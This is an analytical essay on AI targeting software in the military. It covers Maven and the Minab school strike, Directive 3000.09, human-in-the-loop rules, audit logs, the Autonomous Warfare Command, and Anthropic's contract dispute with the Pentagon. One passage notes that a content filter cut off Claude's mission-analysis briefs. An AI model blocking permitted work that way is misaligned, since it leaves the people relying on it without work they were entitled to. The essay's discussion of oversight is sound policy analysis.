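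Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add that strike results come back through the same software used for targeting. If Maven wrongly identifies a building as a headquarters, the report after the strike may well record a destroyed headquarters. The campaign then looks to the commander as if it is going to plan, and the next target list is based on the same mistake.

Asking people to approve every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software before it starts, so that human choices limit the machine's options and the machine doesn't limit theirs. The second part of their essay describes three supporting measures: compulsory human checkpoints when a decision crosses a set escalation threshold, outputs that people can understand, and logs that others can audit. They would allow more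 autonomy when time is short and require more human involvement when the risk is high.

The diagnosis is convincing but incomplete. The paper says that early uses of AI in surveillance have already shown how a machine's shortlist narrows what people consider, but it gives no figures for how often this happens or how much it matters. Human staffs also make shortlists. A general in 2003 did not see every site that her analysts had rejected, but she could ask a colonel why a fuel store was missing, and he could usually remember.

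Whether making decisions earlier protects civilians depends on which decisions are made earlier. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the children in Minab, because the software had no record of a school there. A rule that no building may go on the list without a recent satellite picture, and a fresh judgment of what the picture shows, might have. This second rule specifies what the commander must know before she acts, rather than only what she wants. Software can enforce it fairly easily if it records the date of each image. A commander under orders to hit 1,000 targets in a day would be tempted to waive the rule, but she would have to do so deliberately, and the log would contain her name.

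Lavender is a warning about the rest of the proposal. Before a program can apply an instruction such as "avoid unnecessary harm to civilians", someone has to turn it into a number, and that one judgment replaces thousands. Such early choices can make a campaign more careful or more deadly. If the number allows too much harm, the software repeats the mistake at every address, and nobody has to consider any particular family.

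A person taking the last look can also still catch some things that no earlier choice could account for. A bus may stop beside the launcher while the aircraft is carrying the missile to its release point, and only someone watching the video at that moment can call off the attack. The best information about a moving target may arrive at the end of the process. Annett and Giordano's case is much stronger for a fixed building that planners chose weeks earlier.

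### What happens to the saved time

Commanders can reasonably reply that software that takes over the collecting leaves people more time to judge. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* quotes Cooper as saying that AI helps his leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". In a video that Lyngaas describes, Stanley said that before Maven, people moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. That work did not improve anyone's judgment.

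Whether the reply works depends on how many targets the headquarters then has to handle. Take a cell of ten people who each deal with one target at a time. Before the software arrives, a target takes 50 minutes of collecting and 10 minutes of judgment. The software cuts the collecting to 5 minutes:

| Arrangement | Targets an hour | Minutes of collecting per target | Minutes of judgment per target |
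|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| With it, at the old pace | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| With it, judging for as long as before | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| With it, under orders to handle 100 an hour | 100 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same software can multiply the time for judgment by five or cut it to a tenth. The cell could also quadruple its output and still spend at least as long judging each target as before. The commander who sets the pace decides which of these happens, though she may be acting on orders.

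The public evidence on Iran looks more like the bottom row than the second. Officials say that the demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and none has said that reviewers used the time Maven saved to examine each site for longer. The force also had fewer people assigned to consider harm to civilians. The software did not require either change. Armed forces have tried to shorten the targeting cycle since the Second World War, when it could take weeks or months, and Hegseth could have bought Maven and kept the civilian harm teams.

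Palantir's response to Minab gives the commanders' side some support. The company has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They use the machine's speed for checking, as would an automatic comparison with public maps. They also make more work for people, since somebody has to resolve each flag. If 5 percent of 1,000 targets are flagged and each flag takes an hour to resolve, the headquarters has to schedule 50 hours of staff time.

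The logs that Annett and Giordano want would do much to settle the argument. A useful log would record when each reviewer opened and closed a target's file, what evidence they looked at, how old the newest picture was, and whether they changed or rejected the recommendation. It would also keep the options the software dropped. Investigators could then compare the targets that staff approved in the rush before 28 February with those they approved later, when the pace had eased. If the commanders are right, time for judgment held steady or grew as collecting got faster. If their critics are right, both that time and the share of recommendations rejected fell as the daily number of targets rose.

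Recording how long officers spend on each review would not be enough, because an officer can look at a wrong label for an hour and still miss the error. The logs would also have to record what each strike hit, preferably from a source other than the database that produced the target. To test directly whether the software narrows choices, experienced planners could review a sample of the options it dropped without seeing its scores. If they would have restored only two or three of the 360 sites, the shortlist did little harm.

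The Pentagon may not have such records. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, when pressed about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about any connection between Maven and Minab. NDTV reports that the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

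Central Command could test how well reviewers checked targets, without new records of how long they took, by running Maven's new checking functions over the target list as it stood on 27 February. Analysts would then look up what each flagged building was. If the school is the only serious error, the reviewers did fairly well under great pressure and missed one terrible case, but if there are forty such errors, they were approving the labels on the list without checking what the buildings were.

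## How rules and policy debates divide decisions between people and AI

How thoroughly a headquarters has to check its targeting software depends largely on whether the rules treat it as a weapon. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It covers weapons that can choose their own targets. Software that only recommends targets to a person may fall outside it, although commanders use this kind of AI most.

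### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that it kept the phrase without explaining it.

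The phrase refers to judgment over the use of force, which is broader than approval of each shot. A commander who sends ten armed drones into a valley may therefore have used an appropriate level of judgment by choosing the valley, the time and the kind of target.

Other paragraphs of the directive are more specific. The drones must finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and if they can't, they must break off or ask an operator. They must also work against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a display they can readily understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Most of these requirements concern what people know and decide before the launch.

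The directive also allows for some unintended attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no error rate. An under secretary of defense is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any error rate would be in another document.

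Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy in 2023, said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Admiral Bradley's successor could therefore drop the promise to always keep a human in the loop without breaking the directive.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does make autonomous weapons harder to introduce. Three senior officials must approve each weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the fielding stage. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that it has been tested under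 realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure.

Whether a weapon needs this review depends mostly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who approves an attack on three specific launchers in an orchard has selected a group, but one who tells a drone to attack any launcher it finds has not.

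Applied to the weapons discussed so far, the definitions give these results:

| System | Likely category | What a person decides | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack after the pilot has picked the vehicle | Semi-autonomous | The target | No |
| Missile that picks one ship from a flotilla an officer has approved | Semi-autonomous | The group | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | When to switch the mode on, and whether to stop it | No, because of an exemption for defence |
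| Ten drones that search a valley for launchers | Autonomous | The area, the time and the type of target | Yes, twice |
| Software that ranks buildings for a duty officer | Probably not a weapon | Which recommendations to accept | No |

The exemption for defence covers only systems that an operator supervises and that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base, vehicle or ship, and their targets must be equipment. A commander would struggle to use it to justify automatic fire against a rocket battery before it launched, because she would be attacking the battery and its crew, and there would be nothing in the air to intercept. These limits address much of the worry that armies could relabel any urgent attack as defence.

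One weakness is that the categories depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the proper approval, which is a real restriction on a disciplined force. But if jamming starts to cut pilots' radio links to drones that already have a fully autonomous mode, commanders will be under strong pressure to ask for a waiver, and the drones will need no further engineering.

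### Software that only recommends a target

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System does not launch weapons, so it can easily fall under this exclusion. Connecting the software to a weapon may not change much, because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to use autonomy to find and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the target.

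A duty officer who accepts a recommendation after looking at it for ten seconds has probably met this condition, and so has an officer who picks from 40 sites after software has ruled out 360 others. The strike on the school in Minab would also have looked unremarkable under the directive, since people approved the target and the missiles reached it. The error was in a database that the directive doesn't cover.

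The directive can arguably be read more broadly. It defines target selection as identifying a target or group of targets "for engagement", and software that puts a building on a recommended strike list comes close to doing that. If one click then sends a fire order to a rocket launcher, it is hard to separate the advice from the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, though it acknowledges that this would require a new definition and changes to regulation, doctrine and training.

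Before forces use an autonomous weapon, the three officials must verify that its displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. Under the change, a headquarters using Maven might similarly have to show that its officers catch the software's mistakes, perhaps by planting known errors in an exercise. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, which would help investigators after a bad strike.

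The broader definition would require many more reviews. Maven also tracks ammunition and moves reports between headquarters, and three busy Pentagon officials shouldn't have to approve a new supply display. A narrower definition might cover only the functions that propose, rank or discard targets. Developers would then have to keep those functions separate from the rest, which may be difficult because Maven's main advantage is that it connects everything.

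Some rules already apply to decision support software. The laws of war require commanders to verify their targets whatever tools they use. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, which call for methods that its staff can audit and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets of "responsible AI", such as testing and monitoring systems while they are in use.

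The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how well these tenets work. Its report of 14 October 2026 covered ten projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials questioned said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once troops had it. Six said their teams had identified risks of using the system in operations.

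Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when a gap in the paperwork matters less. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The Pentagon division that helps teach people about them was allowed to hire ten staff but had filled three of the posts by February. Three people can't follow hundreds of projects closely, so each project team mostly has to check itself.

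### From "in" the loop to "on" it

The Pentagon's priorities for AI in 2026 were speed and wider use. A January memo promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth also ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

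Much of this matches what the officers want. General Rainey was "all in" on AI that informs commanders, and the Finnish officers thought that limiting AI to routine work would weaken their side. An AI-first force could still have a person approve every strike. But "any lawful use" conflicts with the officers' views, because American law and policy allow more than Rainey or Bradley would.

A change to the doctrine on choosing targets is harder to reconcile with their position. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the military approved in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is almost exactly the step from having a human in the loop to having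 one on the loop. The chapter adds that fast wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Admiral Cooper said that same month that humans are "always in the loop", which can still be true because he was describing the war with Iran and the chapter describes a later war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". How much this promise covers depends on which decisions count as "critical". If a headquarters treats choosing which 40 sites to show an officer as routine, software can do it without breaking the promise.

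The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any. It adds material on reducing harm to civilians, although Hegseth had cut most of the staff who do that work. The doctrine is not classified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, so outsiders cannot compare the new edition with what Cooper's headquarters did.

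### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), hints at what a new version of the directive might contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A drone that a person watches and can stop meets this definition, so the requirement is closer to supervision than to approval. The order requires the new directive to respect the chain of command, but it doesn't require a person to approve a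 strike.

Its section on accountability may also disappoint anyone who shares Bradley's concern about who answers for a strike. The section makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance of Americans, but it doesn't mention people in other countries who could be hit by a strike.

Another part of the order could do more for decision support. It instructs officials to write a separate policy, also within 90 days, on governing AI in all national security systems, with reporting requirements. That policy could cover targeting software whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Outsiders' ability to check would depend on what officials publish, and the order also calls for a classified annex.

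Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in Iraq as a Marine, objected to the hurry. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version of the policy shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He worried about friendly fire and about losing the use of bases in allied countries after an accident. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. These arguments are largely military and don't depend on support for arms control.

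Gallego also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of recommendations from AI decision support systems, and he wanted an answer by 26 June. It was a good question, because the directive hardly covers these systems. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has told the public very little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the three officials have protected people by rejecting several dangerous designs, or whether the existing reviews have mostly added paperwork because the officials approved everything or waived them.

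### A command for autonomous warfare

While officials worked on the directive, Hegseth was planning a headquarters that would produce many more of the weapons the directive governs. In April he told Congress about a smaller "sub-unified command", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. By 30 September the plan had grown into the Autonomous Warfare Command, with a one-year project to prepare it.

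A memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command to have its first working capability by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project, Agincourt, is named after the English longbowmen's victory over a larger French army in 1415.

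It is less certain that the command will exist on time. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs a statute, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The article adds that the special powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchases may need legislation. Under the November memo, Hegseth can delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress does not act. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may well not act.

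The command's approved mission is about building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. It does not specify who should approve their attacks. Unmanned systems include supply boats and drones whose pilots pick every target, so a new headquarters for them does not by itself conflict with the officers' caution. Bradley's troops could use the command's drones with a person in the loop.

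The conflict is more likely to come from the pace. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote on 19 October that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" would determine which systems grow. They also promised that nobody would declare a system "ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Bradley would probably like that promise. But the directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before troops use it, and they can learn about its combat performance only afterwards.

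The directive also requires a new review when a change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures takes a weapon outside its earlier approval. With a few expensive missiles, this is manageable. Imagine that the command had 100 types of autonomous drone, updated each of them every two weeks, and that one update in ten was large enough to need a review:

100 × 26 × 0.1 = 260 reviews a year

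That is one review for every working day, not counting the separate reviews at the development stage. These numbers are invented, but they show why the definition of a "substantial" change could matter more than the phrase about human judgment. Officials could keep the review serious by approving a range of changes in advance and testing each update automatically. They could also keep up by raising the threshold until hardly any update counts as substantial, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they had done.

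A rival Senate plan would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, the National Law Review reports. The command would judge whether drones are ready, even though its success would depend on fielding them quickly. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's separate testing office sets the standards for realistic tests, and that independence is worth keeping.

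### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to Common Dreams, it lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and by April was facing a government blacklist and legal battles. The dispute followed from Hegseth's January order, since a supplier that accepts any lawful use can't also exclude some lawful uses.

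Trump's June order, which sets out the government's side, requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with firms, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the order's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

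A commander has good reason to want this protection. If a supplier could switch off her planning software during a missile attack, it would have more power over the base's defence than most of her officers. Even an unintended refusal, such as when a content filter cut off Claude's briefs in the tests of mission analysis, could do harm during a war. The government can also argue that it is more accountable than a supplier, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive.

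The case for the restrictions is partly that the law permits uses a company may consider unsafe. Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense approved the current version, so officials can change it without a vote in Congress. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets can't assume that limiting the model to lawful uses would rule out that task. The company also knows more than its customer about how the model fails. Manufacturers of other dangerous products refuse some sales for similar reasons. The June order forbids only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, so it would do little to reassure a company with wider concerns.

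Part of this disagreement looks solvable, because a company's power to interrupt a system during an operation is different from a limit both sides agree on before signing. Anthropic could sell a model with no remote switch under a contract that excluded weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon could look elsewhere for those. The June order makes this harder because it tells agencies to use contracts to remove a supplier's ability to prevent use, and officials could interpret a clause that excludes a use as such an ability.

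Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is close to the generals' own. Bradley would presumably not have used Claude to choose and attack targets without human involvement, whatever the contract allowed. The dispute was about who may set the limit, and a commander can side with Hegseth on that question while agreeing with Anthropic about the weapons.

Neither side's position did much to limit decision support. A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not rule out Claude's reported use in flagging potential targets in Iran, as long as people approved the strikes, and it would not have protected the school in Minab.

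### What Congress could require

Unlike a directive, which depends on the officials who sign it, a law would last until Congress changed it. Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed such a law, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. According to its opening lines, the bill would set a policy on "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems" and establish requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. Its supporters evidently didn't want to look opposed to the technology. Because the requirements apply to "AI capabilities" as well as weapons, they could cover software that doesn't fire weapons.

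The Senate's armed services committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defence bill. The House committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, according to the Arms Control Association. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the proposed law still does not detail what human judgment means.

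Oliverio reports a warning about human approval from the hearing on 16 September, which gave Congress a reason to be more specific. Congress could leave "appropriate" undefined and ask for evidence instead. The law could require the Pentagon to measure how many planted errors officers catch, keep the recommendations they reject, and be able to tell investigators whether AI had a part in a particular strike. The Pentagon could not tell investigators whether AI had a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq. These requirements would apply equally well to a drone and to a ranked list, so Congress would not have to decide first whether Maven is a weapon.

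Publishing all the results would help an enemy, but congressional committees already receive classified reports and could compare the figures from year to year. The Pentagon might object that recording everything slows the staff down. Software that already logs each message could probably record most of it automatically, though someone would still have to plant the errors and study what happened.

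None of this had become law by the autumn. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had not passed the defence bill and that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. A new majority can hold hearings and demand documents straight away, but a law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

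### Britain and the talks at the United Nations

Britain's policy is much like the American one. The defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising an attack or setting limits beforehand, so the policy did not promise a person in the loop for each strike either. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. Without a definition, a minister can truthfully promise never to use fully autonomous weapons without saying which weapons that rules out. The ministry's later rules on dependable AI are broader than the American directive in that they cover AI across defence, including software that only advises.

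The United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons, which countries have discussed for more than a decade in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, where no country has a veto. A treaty from either forum might forbid the ten drones from searching the valley alone, but it would probably leave a ranked target list to national rules.

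American officials have their own reason to keep the option of autonomous weapons, since competitors may develop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* discusses the possibility that the United States would then do the same. It also notes that a growing number of states and private organisations want regulation or a ban. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that a treaty could work even without the main military powers. She cited the agreements on land mines and cluster munitions, which other states negotiated first. She says major powers eventually followed the norms those agreements set.

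The comparison with land mines is encouraging but not exact. An inspector can recognise a land mine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ in whether their software waits for a pilot to pick the target, and an army could change that with an update after the inspector has left. Inspectors would need access to the drones' logs, as American investigators do, and few armies are likely to give those to a foreign government during a war.
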